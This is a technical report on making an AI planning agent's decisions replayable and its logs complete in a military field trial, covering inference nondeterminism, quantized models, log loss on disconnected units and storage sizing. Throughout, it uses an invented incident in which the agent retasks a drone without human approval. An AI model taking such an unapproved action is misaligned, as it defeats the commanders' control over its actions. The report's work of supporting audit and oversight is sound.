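Even with identical settings, the scores can vary slightly. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it may round after every addition, and the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a computer starts with 10²⁰. If it adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

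A model computes its scores from many such sums, and a GPU splits each sum into parts. How the software splits them depends partly on the size of the batch, the group of requests it processes together. If a second officer starts a session while the first is waiting, the batch grows, and the software may add the first officer's numbers in a different order.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the variation comes mainly from changing batch size. Many developers blamed GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this plays no part when a model generates text. On one GPU, 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication gave identical results.

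Different GPU types can also add numbers in different orders. The order can vary even on the same GPU, depending on how the server divides a long context into chunks and whether it reuses cached results from an earlier call.

These differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. With greedy decoding, the two runs chose different words and then continued from different texts.

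A seed doesn't prevent this because it controls only the random draw, not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, put everything that determines an output into one formula:

$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)$$

The output $y$ depends on the prompt $x$, the seed $s$, the model's code and weights $M$, the deployment $D$, the calculation settings $T$, and the batch state $B$. $D$ includes the inference software and the GPUs. The system fixes $T$ in advance, and $T$ does not stand for temperature here. $B$ covers the other requests and the cache. Testers can record everything except $B$ either once or once per call. $B$ can change with every token, so removing its influence is much easier than recording it.

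### How much the output varies

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which the model gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight.

Yuan and colleagues ran four smaller models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With greedy decoding in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 contest problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations. On another problem set, over 90% of its answers were not identical across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% differed, but this format doubles the memory and time needed.

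If a brigade runs its replays in a rear data center, a different type of GPU there can change the model's outputs. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of problems, using three types of Nvidia GPU. Between 31% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed between at least two GPU types, depending on the model and the problems.

Most of these differences in wording may not affect the result. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, the model's final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. An agent is more sensitive, because each output becomes part of the next context. *AgentReplay* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 runs of an agent on each of two programming tasks, all with greedy decoding. On one task, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck in unproductive loops. The agent's tools ran live, so they may have contributed to the variation.

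Resampling is less fragile because it measures a rate. When Yuan and colleagues sampled outputs at temperature 0.7 and averaged several runs, the standard deviation of BF16 accuracy across configurations was at most 1.7 percentage points. Measurements by Cooper and colleagues also suggest that the effect on each token is small. Changing the GPU shifted the gap between the two leading scores by a median of 0.063, which at temperature 1 would turn an even choice into one of 51.6% against 48.4%. Small shifts can accumulate over a long output, and an average over many problems can hide a large change in one of them. But if the agent retasks the drone in 90 of 100 resamples, a different GPU alone is unlikely to be the reason.

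### What deterministic inference costs

Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same input and seed always give the same output. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by writing GPU routines that add numbers in the same order at any batch size. When it tested them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds and the standard version took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on this work for SGLang, a widely used inference server. vLLM, another widely used server, also has a deterministic mode.

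Deterministic modes can be slow. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a batch of 11 requests on SGLang produced 931 tokens per second, but the whole batch slowed to 415 when one of them needed a deterministic answer. The paper proposes generating tokens quickly, checking them afterwards with a fixed calculation, and redoing any that don't match.

Other systems from 2026 also aim to reduce the slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but stop the batch from influencing which one the software picks. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of each batch instead and reports 5.4 to 6.9% more delay. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding and reports 15 to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant approach. The developers measured their own systems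 on different models and workloads, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems.

A mode that works for one model can fail for another. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether the scores matched to the last bit after they changed how the server handled the same text. The table gives their results for vLLM with one of its two tested attention routines, as matching pairs out of all pairs compared:

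| Model and mode | Other requests in the batch | Context split into different chunks | Output read back as input | Start of context taken from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, standard | 70/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 3/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |

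The chosen token often stays the same even when the scores don't match, so these numbers overstate the effect on an agent's actions. They are still a good reason for a brigade to test its own model before relying on such a mode.

Deterministic modes also don't usually give the same output on another type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues built routines that give matching results across GPU types for most of a model's arithmetic, and the results for only one problem in all their tests still differed between GPUs. A brigade may find it simpler to keep a spare server of the same type as the one in the vehicle.

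### One request at a time

Shah reports that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly when it handles a single stream of requests. He gives no measurements, and his software measures how often the replayed action matches instead of assuming a match. But his observation fits the explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, because the batch size never changes with a single stream. Gond and colleagues also used a run that handled one request at a time as their reference for correct output.

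Many edge installations resemble this case, with one model on one machine serving a small staff. The brigade in the invented trial could set its server to process one call at a time. With 2,400 calls in a 12-hour day, the server has an average of 18 seconds for each. It can keep up if calls take less than that on average, though an officer will sometimes have to wait for another officer's call to finish.

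The cache can still cause a difference. In the vehicle, the server probably reused its results from call 37 when it processed call 38. If a tester sends only call 38 to a freshly started server, the server has to compute everything again, and in tests by Qin and colleagues standard vLLM usually gave slightly different scores in that situation. The brigade can turn off the cache during the trial, which slows the server somewhat, or the testers can replay the session's calls in order so that the cache fills in the same way. Exact repetition also requires the same software and type of GPU.

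An exact replay proves that the record is faithful, but it can't show how often the agent would act that way. To estimate that rate, testers have to keep the recorded temperature and use a new seed for each sample.

### What to keep of the output

The server should save the output as token IDs as well as text. The same word can be encoded as one token or two, so converting the text back into tokens may not give the original sequence. Pan and colleagues store token IDs for this reason. They also store the reason each output ended, which shows whether the model finished or hit a length limit halfway through a tool call.

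**Token probabilities** are also worth keeping, at least for the five most likely tokens at each position. If the record shows that "retask" had a probability of 3% at the point where the agent chose it, testers have evidence that the choice was unlikely, even if the vendor has retired the model and they can't rerun it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) uses token probabilities to measure variation across several types of processor, because the probabilities can differ even where the chosen tokens are the same.

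The record must show whether the probabilities were calculated before or after the temperature and cut-offs were applied. Each probability depends on everything the model had already written. If the model had already concluded in its reasoning that the drone should move, "retask" might have a probability of 99% even though that reasoning was itself unusual.

**Reasoning text** is the text that many models write before their answer or tool call. The brigade can save all of it when the model runs on the brigade's own server, but some vendors of hosted models return only a summary, or nothing. An investigator may be able to learn roughly what the model considered from a summary, but testers can't use it to restart the model halfway through its reasoning or to find the token at which the reasoning turned toward retasking. They can still resample the whole call, since the model writes new reasoning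 each time.

Some vendors return hidden reasoning as an encrypted block for the harness to send back with the next call. The recorder should keep this block even though the testers can't read it, because it is part of the model's input on that call. Labeling each piece of reasoning as full, summarized, encrypted or missing would prevent an investigator from mistaking a summary for the model's original reasoning.

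### Models that route tokens among experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer sends each token to a few of that layer's many subnetworks, called experts. Pan and colleagues tested a model with 40 layers and 256 experts per layer, eight of which are used for each token. Small numerical differences can change which experts are used, so identical tokens may pass through different ones.

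Pan and colleagues built AgentReplay to compare the speed of inference servers on identical work. It records the input and output tokens, the experts the router chose, and how long each tool call took. During replay, the model calculates its scores as usual, but AgentReplay replaces each token it picks with the recorded one. It can also replace the router's choices with the recorded ones. On one task, the spread in running time fell from 25.6% of the average to 0.7%.

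Because AgentReplay forces the recorded tokens, it can't show what the model would have chosen. Testers could adapt the method by forcing the tokens and experts up to a chosen point in call 38, then letting the model continue freely. That would reproduce the original calculation more closely than sending the tokens alone, although the scores could still differ slightly. At one byte per expert, recording the expert choices takes 320 bytes per token, compared with about four for the token number. A unit could reasonably limit this recording to rehearsals, to find out whether the expert choices affect the agent's actions.

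### A compressed model in the vehicle

A vehicle's server has limited memory, so the contractor may install a quantized model. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight but only about 4 GB at 4 bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and the spacing between them differs from one group of weights to another. If the spacing is 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. This error is the same at every call, so testers can't average it out by sampling more outputs.

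The measurements by Yuan, Cooper, Qin and their colleagues don't show how much quantization changes an agent's behavior, because all three groups ran their models without it. They do suggest that it will change individual outputs, since reordering additions was often enough to do so. How often the agent waits for approval might stay the same or shift considerably. A similar benchmark score wouldn't show that the agent's behavior was unchanged, because new errors on some cases can cancel out improvements on others. Pan and colleagues point out that replaying recorded responses can't show whether quantization has preserved quality.

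A rear data center may well have the uncompressed original of the vehicle's model under the same product name. Suppose the compressed model retasks the drone in 40 of 100 resamples of call 38, and the original does so in five. Testers who used the original would dismiss the incident as a fluke, although the model in the vehicle would retask the drone again in two out of five such situations. Testers should therefore copy the model files from the vehicle and check the hashes before any replay.

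If they expect to have only the original model later, they should compare the two models before the trial. For example, they could take 50 calls from rehearsals, including some in which the agent had a retasking ready but no approval for it, and resample each one 20 times on both models. That takes 2,000 calls, fewer than the brigade uses in a day.

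## How records from disconnected units get cut short

A brigade can correctly record every context, tool result and approval and still lose part of the record before the testers open it. Truncation means any such loss, whether software cuts a text short, overwrites old entries, keeps only some sessions, sends a summary instead of the text, or fails to send anything. The risk is high at the disconnected edge, where a deployed unit's computers have a weak, intermittent or absent link to a rear data center.

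### Running AI without the cloud

Several US military programs in 2026 aimed to keep AI tools working where network links are limited or gone. EdgeRunner OS, an AI platform that runs on local hardware, is supposed to keep working in these conditions. The Navy cleared it for data up to the Secret level, according to Spider's Web's *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026).

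The Marine Corps planned to evaluate software from a company called Ditto, which connects radios, phones and drones directly to one another so that AI tools can run locally without the cloud (Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*). The evaluation is part of Project Dynamis, the Marines' effort to share battlefield data faster. ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* says that Ditto synchronizes "mission-essential data". Staff deciding which data are mission-essential would probably rank positions and orders well above an agent's contexts.

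In the Pacific, a special operations command and Amazon Web Services (AWS) planned small computing clusters for battalions, with AI tools at the edge sending data back to the cloud. But in Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*, Joshua Hobgood of AWS says the design assumed a connection only "up to the point of a conflict scenario". An exercise that cuts the link to imitate a conflict would therefore also stop data from reaching the cloud.

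*Future-Proofing the Tactical Edge* notes that terrain, enemy interference and limited infrastructure degrade a unit's communication links. A unit may also switch off its transmitters, because an enemy can locate a radio by its signal. The unit's server depends on a generator or batteries, and the unit may lose the server or erase it so that the enemy can't capture the data on it.

Even a working link can be slow. SINCGARS, a radio the US Army has used for decades, carries at most 16 kilobits per second per channel. Link 16, a NATO data network, has nominal rates of 31.6 to 115.2 kilobits per second. The tool definitions and system instructions in the sessions that Gretz and colleagues recorded came to about 95,000 characters, which would take 48 seconds to send over a SINCGARS channel with no other traffic. Newer radios and satellite terminals are much faster, but the logs still share them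 with mission traffic.

None of these accounts describes what happens to an agent's logs when the link fails. Defense One found it hard to learn even whether the Marines' experiments had cut off the cloud. The closest is TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, in which Andreas Hellander, head of the edge AI company Scaleout, says that a disconnected node in his company's system keeps running its last approved model and stores "detections and telemetry" until a link returns. That is a vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't mention prompts or model outputs. With so little public evidence from military agents, any explanation of how their logs get lost has to rest mostly on civilian databases, cloud services and general logging practice.

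### Logs at the back of the queue

Military networks commonly rank messages by priority. Requests for fire and position reports go first, and an agent's logs probably go last because nobody needs them during the fight. When the link is slow or down, messages wait in a queue of limited size. Once the queue is full, the software has to discard messages, usually those with the lowest priority.

Suppose the invented brigade's link is down from 10:00 to 12:00 and its queue holds 200 log entries, one for each model call. At 200 calls an hour, the queue is full by 11:00. If the software then discards the oldest entries to make room for new ones, the brigade loses its records from the first hour, including the retasking at 10:31. If the software refuses new entries instead, the brigade loses its records from the second hour.

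Either loss shows up in the rear as a run of missing entry numbers. If the entries aren't numbered, the loss looks like an hour when the staff didn't use the agent. Entries that arrive late do less harm, as long as they record when the event happened and not just when they arrived.

The usual remedy is to keep a second copy where the log was recorded. The US Defense Information Systems Agency, which publishes security settings for military computers, has such a rule for Microsoft's database program, listed in STIG Viewer's *SQL Server must be configurable to overwrite audit log records, oldest first* (2025). If availability is the priority and the link to the central log server fails, the database must queue its log entries locally until the link returns or someone collects them by hand. For a brigade, that means driving a disk to the rear, which may well be faster than sending the entries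 by radio.

### Full disks

US federal agencies take their basic rules on log storage from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalog by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under control AU-4, an organization must allocate enough storage to meet its own retention requirement, so one that requires only one day of logs can comply with one day of storage.

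Control AU-5 covers logging failures, including a full disk. The version in CSF Tools' *AU-5* requires the organization to alert designated people within a set time and then take any further action it has specified. The guidance gives three examples of further action, which would leave the invented brigade with very different records. Suppose the brigade's disk holds six hours of entries, the staff works from 07:00 to 19:00, and the agent retasks drone 4 at 10:31.

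| Action when the disk is full | Hours on the disk at 19:00 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the oldest entries | 13:00 to 19:00 | The entry for the retasking disappears at about 16:31 |
| Stop logging | 07:00 to 13:00 | The incident survives, but the agent runs unrecorded for six hours |
| Shut down the system | 07:00 to 13:00 | No call goes unrecorded, but the staff loses the agent at 13:00 |

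Overwriting leaves a tidy record that starts too late, perhaps in the middle of a session. Under the sample requirement, the contractor would hand over the day's record at 06:00 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the data on the incident was overwritten.

A contractor's system may arrive already set to overwrite old records. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US federal agencies, specifies "overwrite oldest record" as the response under AU-5, the control for audit logging failures, according to Cloudaware. The military's own rules differ by product. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists one rule that requires an application to shut down by default when auditing fails, "unless availability is an overriding concern", and another that requires a particular device to overwrite its oldest entries. The SQL Server rule also requires overwriting where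 availability comes first. Most commanders would say availability comes first for a planning agent in the middle of an operation.

Trials can be treated differently under the SQL Server rule, which doesn't apply if the system's documentation indicates that availability does not take precedence over a complete audit trail. The testers should have such a statement added before the first session. They can't do this alone, because the application's owner decides whether availability is paramount, and the official who authorizes the system must agree. Even where overwriting is allowed, the rule calls for enough resources to avoid losing data "in all but the most extreme situations".

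The log should also have its own disk or partition. UpGuard warns in *AU-4* that when logs and applications share storage, a burst of application activity can fill the space the logs need without setting off an alert. UpGuard sells security software and gives no measurements, but the mechanism is simple. On the vehicle's server, an hour of drone video could fill the space meant for contexts.

An optional addition to AU-4 moves the logs regularly to another device. *AU-4(1) Transfer To Alternate Storage*, on myctrl.tools, describes the first store as "transitory", holding logs only until the system can reach the second. This saves space, but software that deletes its local copy on sending will lose entries whenever the transmission fails halfway. The software should delete an entry only after the other device confirms that all of it arrived.

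### Fields with a length limit

Logging software often limits the length of each field or message so that one huge entry can't fill the disk or block the network. An older specification of syslog, a widely used format for sending log messages, limits each message to 1,024 bytes. When text exceeds the limit, software commonly keeps the beginning and drops the rest.

The end of an agent's context is the worst part to lose because it holds the newest messages, which follow the tool definitions and system instructions. If the invented agent's contexts resembled those in the sessions from Gretz and colleagues, a limit of 32,000 characters would save the same part of the tool definitions 2,400 times a day and omit everything the officers wrote.

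Entries the software cuts this way are all exactly the same length, and many end mid-word. In a structured format such as JSON, the closing brackets are missing too, so a program reading the log may reject the whole entry. Testers can raise the limit or split long texts into numbered pieces. They can also save the text as a separate file and log only its name and hash, as long as they transfer the file with the log.

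### Sampled sessions and selected events

Software for monitoring websites commonly keeps only a share of sessions, because one slow page load is much like another. Head sampling selects the sessions to keep as they start. At a rate of 10%, the invented brigade would keep about four of its 40 daily sessions, with a one-in-ten chance of keeping the one with the incident. Tail sampling selects sessions after they end, and typically keeps those with errors or long delays. An unapproved retasking that succeeds promptly produces no error or long delay, so the software would treat it as ordinary.

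Sampling drops whole sessions and leaves the rest intact, so the record looks complete to anyone who doesn't know how many sessions there were. If the harness and the proxy each keep a random 10% of sessions and choose independently, only about 1% will be in both logs. Switching sampling off in every component prevents this loss.

A unit can also log every session but leave out some kinds of event. The NIST catalog allows this, since control AU-2 lets an organization select the event types it will log. In the catalog's example, a system that can log every file access does so only in specific circumstances, to spare performance. Control AU-3 requires each entry to establish what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome, and who or what was involved. The entry "10:31:02, vehicle server, planning agent, retask drone 4, success" would arguably meet that requirement while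 recording none of the agent's context.

However, AU-2 also requires a rationale for why the selected events are adequate for investigating incidents. A log without contexts would be hard to justify on those grounds, so a tester can cite this clause in a dispute with a contractor or a security office.

### Summaries in place of text

A unit on a slow link may send short reports and leave the full text behind. Spacecraft operators have a similar problem when log storage fills up. SPARTA's *AU-5(1)*, part of a catalog of security measures for space systems, suggests that the spacecraft switch to a spare store, give its logs higher priority on the link to the ground, log fewer nonessential events, or save "compact state summaries" until there is room again. SPARTA also recommends making any such change prominent in the data sent to the ground. A brigade would benefit from doing the same, since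 the testers in the rear would know when the full text had stopped.

A summary of call 38 might read "Drone 4 retasked to river crossing, no approval on file". This omits the false "Approval received" label and the misleading tool description, which could explain the retasking. If a language model wrote the summary, it might also add a reason that appeared nowhere in the context. This loss is one of the harder ones to notice because the text is fluent and has no obvious gap.

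The unit should keep the full text on the vehicle and put the text's identifier in the summary so that testers can match the two later.

### Power loss before the data reach the disk

When a program saves a log entry, the operating system usually holds it in memory and writes it to the disk later, often after several seconds. If the power fails before then, the entry is lost, even though the program has carried on as if it were saved.

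Suppose the agent in the example sends drone 4 its new task at 10:31:02, and at 10:31:05 the crew shuts down the server to move the vehicle. The drone flies to the river crossing, but the agent's log on the disk ends at call 37, perhaps with an incomplete entry. Testers would find the order in the control station's log but no matching entry in the agent's log.

A program can prevent this by calling fsync, which makes the operating system write the data to the disk before the program continues. The harness should do this before it sends an order to a drone, because waiting until afterwards risks losing the record. A small battery that lets the server shut down properly also helps, but it won't save the log if someone destroys the vehicle.

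### Several processes writing to one log

On the vehicle's server, the harness, the approval interface and several tools may all add entries to the same file. If two processes find the end of the file at the same moment and both write there, one entry can overwrite the other. If a process writes a long entry in pieces, entries from another process can also end up between them.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured such losses. The system under test sits between an agent and the computer's operating system, decides whether each action may go ahead, and appends every decision and execution to one text file. When the test cases ran one after another, the three most complete versions of the system recorded everything. Jing then had several processes write to the file at once:

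| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Twelve lines were also "torn" (broken). The program that read the file skipped malformed lines without warning, so only a separate count would have revealed them.

Jing fixed the problem with a lock that lets only one process write at a time, a single write for each entry, and an fsync. No entries were lost in tests with one, two, four and eight processes, each repeated five times. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, but an agent that waits seconds for every model output would hardly be slower.

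If the invented trial lost 9.66% of its contexts at random, the chance of having all 38 up to the incident would be only about 2%. The trial's actual loss rate could be much lower or higher than Jing's. The experiment ran on a single Windows computer, other operating systems handle simultaneous writes differently, and the paper doesn't state how many entries each process wrote. Processes that write continuously collide far more often than those on a server that handles a model call every 18 seconds. Still, this type of file is common. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found that most agents use a simple JSON log file, and that malicious tools can overwrite it. A contractor who has tested the recorder with only one officer at one screen has not shown that it keeps every entry when many processes write at once.

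### Classified prompts

Secrecy can shorten a record even when every disk and radio works. An agent that plans reconnaissance receives orders, unit positions and reports about the enemy, and a log that copies its contexts contains the same secrets. On a platform cleared for Secret data, such as EdgeRunner OS, the log will generally need the same protection as the data.

Security staff may then redact the log before anyone outside the unit can read it. Guidance for civilian systems also favors keeping less. Pirch and colleagues say that logging must be selective because logs may contain sensitive data, and NIST suggests limiting additional detail to what the audit explicitly needs. If the software replaces each deleted passage with a marker, testers can at least see that something is missing. Without markers, they may unknowingly resample a context the model never received.

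The log may also stay on the vehicle because no one is allowed to send it over the available network. In GovCIO Media's *Marine Corps, Coast Guard Lay Groundwork for AI Operations*, William White, the Coast Guard's chief information officer for intelligence, says that people sometimes overclassify what they are trying to move between security domains, which hinders delivery. Agent logs seem especially prone to overclassification because one session can mix a question about the weather with a Secret map overlay, and the easiest course is to treat the whole file as Secret. The testers then have to work where the file is allowed or wait for a review.

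The final risk is that the record gets erased. A brigade that has borrowed a server from a contractor will probably have to wipe its disks before returning it, and a crew about to lose its vehicle may have to wipe them in a hurry. If the disk is encrypted, deleting the key is enough to make everything on it unreadable. Since no record would be left to show the erasure, testers would have to rely on paperwork showing who wiped the disk and when.

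The test plan should therefore include a security officer's agreement on where the log may go, and name the person who confirms, before any wipe, that a complete copy exists on an approved encrypted disk. In an emergency wipe, only the hours already copied will survive, so the log should be copied during the trial. These steps are based on ordinary rules for classified data, because there is no public information on how military units have handled the classified logs of AI agents.

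### Losses during the busiest hours

Field records probably lose more entries when a battle intensifies, so the surviving entries give a less accurate picture of the day than they would if losses were random. As fighting picks up, more officers use the agent, more drones send video, and more mission traffic competes with the logs for the link, so disks fill faster and queues overflow sooner. During these hours, an agent is also likely to have a retasking ready while the officer who should approve it is busy.

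A failed link could cause both the agent's behavior and the gap in the record of it. If the duty officer is at another site, the approval can't reach the agent, which must then wait or go ahead without it. The same failure keeps the log of that decision from leaving the vehicle.

This argument is an inference, since no study cited here compares the loss of log entries with activity in a military unit. Jing found that losses rose with the number of processes writing at once, which supports part of the argument. UpGuard's warning about bursts of activity is also consistent with it, but is not backed by data.

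A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much it could matter. Let a tenth of the day's calls fall in a busy period in which the recorder loses 30% of them, while it loses 0.5% of the rest:

$$P(\text{lost}) = 0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.005 = 0.0345$$

The record lacks about 3.5% of its calls, but it could lack a much larger share of the moments when the agent could have retasked a drone without approval. If 80% of those moments came in the busy period, when 30% of calls are missing, and the rest came when only 0.5% are missing, then the record lacks 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.005, or about 24%, of them.

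Some losses would follow a different pattern. Overwriting removes the earliest hours, whether quiet or busy. A unit that has switched off its radios to hide may be doing very little, so a long gap in the rear copy could cover an uneventful night. Officers under heavy pressure might also stop using the agent and plan by voice, and the busiest hour of the battle would then produce few model calls to lose.

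## Fitting the record to the available storage and bandwidth

A complete record of the invented trial contains 2,400 contexts a day, plus outputs, tool results and images. All of it probably fits on the vehicle's disk. Sending it to the rear is much harder, and how long that takes depends mainly on whether the recorder stores repeated text more than once and how many images the agent uses.

### Sizing a day of the invented trial

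Let the first context of a session have $C$ tokens, let each call add $g$ tokens of output and tool results, and let the session have $N$ calls. The context of call $k$ then has $C + (k-1)g$ tokens. A recorder that saves every context whole stores the sum of these:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \bigl(C + (k-1)g\bigr) = NC + g\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

A recorder that saves each new piece of text only once stores about

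$$C + gN$$

A hypothetical agent makes 60 calls a session. Its context starts at 8,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 per call. At 4 bytes per token, which is about right for English prose, saving the whole context at every call takes 480,000 + 2,655,000 = 3,135,000 tokens, or 12.5 MB a session. Saving each piece of context only once takes 98,000 tokens, or 0.39 MB.

Assume also that each session includes 20 images of 2 MB, and that the logs get 16 kilobits per second of the link, which is all that one SINCGARS channel can carry. That is 2,000 bytes per second. A day of 40 sessions then looks like this:

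| What the brigade keeps | Size per day | Time to send | Time to fill a 1 TB disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every context whole, text only | 502 MB | 70 hours | 5.5 years |
| Each new piece of text once | 15.7 MB | 2.2 hours | 175 years |
| 800 images, each saved once | 1.6 GB | 9 days | 21 months |

The link limits the text far more than the disk does. Under the sample requirement, the contractor delivers each day's record by 06:00, and the staff stops work at 19:00, which leaves 11 hours to send it. In that time the link can carry 79 MB if it never drops, which is enough for the text stored once but only a sixth of the whole contexts. The images would take nine days to send, regardless of how the recorder stored the text.

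Images can also fill the disk if the recorder saves them inside the contexts. Suppose the agent receives a new image every third call and each one stays in the context until the session ends. The 20 images then appear 630 times across the 60 contexts. They take up 1.26 GB a session and about 50 GB a day, which fills a 1 TB disk in less than three weeks. Many harnesses also encode images as text, which makes them a third larger. Saving each image once as a separate file avoids the repeated copies.

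### Checking the assumptions against real sessions

Real sessions vary much more in length than the invented ones. The 10,056 sessions that Gretz and colleagues released average 24 calls each. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 programming sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. Those average 84 calls, but the median is about 16, and one session in a hundred has more than 1,100. Session length affects storage most when the recorder saves whole contexts. With the invented settings, a session of 120 calls saved that way takes 3.7 times as much space as one of 60, but only 1.9 times as much if the recorder saves each piece once.

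The assumed growth of 1,500 tokens per call is a little low. In the sessions from Zhu and colleagues, when the context grew, the average increase was 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The assumed starting context of 8,000 tokens may be far too low, since the tool definitions and system instructions in the command-line sessions from Gretz and colleagues came to roughly 24,000 tokens. In an example they give from another benchmark, with 487 tool definitions, one call had an input of 113,467 tokens.

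With a starting context of 24,000 tokens and growth of 1,800 tokens, the hypothetical day produces 740 MB if every context is stored whole, or 21 MB if each piece is stored only once. Sending the whole contexts would take 103 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for the smaller record, so the brigade would face the same choice as before.

Zhu and colleagues report token totals that help check the ratio between the two methods. Their agents received 54.9 billion input tokens, and the servers could reuse all but 2.34 billion from earlier calls. Whole contexts would therefore take at least 23 times as much space as the new input. In the invented trial, they took 32 times as much space as all new text. The true ratio for Zhu and colleagues' agents is higher than 23, because most of the 2.34 billion tokens were old text that the servers had dropped from their caches and had to process again.

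Neither formula accounts for compaction, which occurred in 9.7% of these sessions. Compaction shortens the later contexts, so whole-context storage takes less space than its formula gives. Compaction doesn't shrink a store of single pieces, because that store has to hold both the old text and the new summary.

The assumption of 20 images is the weakest one. NVIDIA's *benchmark datasets* lists recordings of agents that operate a computer, with one screenshot per request. If the planning agent received a map image at every call, the brigade would collect 4.8 GB a day, and each day's data would take 28 days to send. If the harness shrank each of the original 20 images to 200 KB, sending the copies the model received would take 22 hours.

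The brigade should replace all these numbers with its own from more than one rehearsal before the trial. When Gretz and colleagues reran recorded tasks live, about one rerun in twenty on one benchmark used roughly five or more times as many input tokens as the recording. The total for 40 sessions should vary less, but the storage plan still needs a generous margin.

### Storing repeated text once

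To avoid storing the same content twice, the recorder splits each request into parts, such as a tool definition, a message or an image, and computes a hash of each part. It saves a part only if it hasn't seen that hash before. For each request, it also saves an ordered list of the hashes, which testers can use to rebuild the context.

Contractors' software often does the opposite. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data eight agent frameworks left on disk after running the same tasks. On tasks that used 600 KB of documents, LangGraph left an average of 5.10 MB and the OpenAI Agents SDK left 0.33 MB, although the conversation history could be rebuilt from either. In another test, the agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times. Saving the full history once per round would take about 40 MB, counting only the file's text, but LangGraph left 323 MB. A default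 recorder can therefore need several times more space than the first formula predicts.

Yu and colleagues then wrote a program of about 300 lines that moved each string longer than 1 KB into a compressed store and left its hash in the record. The records shrank by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and all 310 files passed the restoration tests. Some of the reduction came from ordinary compression, and the documents were synthetic, so a brigade's orders may compress less.

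Compressing the whole record as one archive shrank it even more, about 136-fold for LangGraph, but testers have to unpack the entire archive before they can read any of it. The brigade could send a copy of the record as an archive and keep a searchable store on the vehicle.

These results are weaker evidence for an exact replay for two reasons. The restored JSON files had to contain the same data but did not have to match the originals character for character, and formatting can affect a model's output. Most of the frameworks also kept the system instructions in their program code rather than in the record. The recorder should therefore work from the proxy's raw requests and save a hash of each complete request, so testers can confirm that a rebuilt context exactly matches the original request.

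A storage system that removes duplicate blocks automatically may find almost none of this repetition. In one LangGraph database, a search of the individual entries found about 12 copies of the average byte, but a search of the raw file found almost no duplication. The database had split long texts across small pages, so identical texts no longer lined up.

A simpler method is to compare each context with the previous one and save only what follows their shared beginning. *Hearsay* (2026) tested this on the logs of three programming agents, two of which rewrite their whole history file at every step. Saving every version took 7.61 times as much space as the agents' own record, and saving only the part after the shared beginning took 1.95 times as much. The method saves little space when something near the top of the context changes. For example, if the harness puts the current time in the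 system instructions, the recorder has to save nearly the whole context again at every call.

Storing each piece of text only once takes little computing time but makes the record more fragile. Damage to the single copy of the tool definitions would spoil all 2,400 of the day's contexts. The brigade should keep the store on two disks. It could also save every twentieth context whole. These full copies would add only 32 MB a day and would never have to go over the link.

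The lists of hashes add about 0.12 MB a session, nearly a third as much as the text, if each context lists all its parts at 32 bytes per hash. Each list could instead refer to the previous one and add only the new parts, but then losing one list would make it impossible to rebuild the later contexts in that session.

### Replacing a file with its hash

The recorder can keep only a file's hash if an identical copy of the file is safe elsewhere. This suits large files that don't change during the trial, such as models, map sheets and equipment manuals. A 4 GB model would take 23 days to send over the assumed link, but the testers can copy it before the vehicle leaves and check its hash afterwards.

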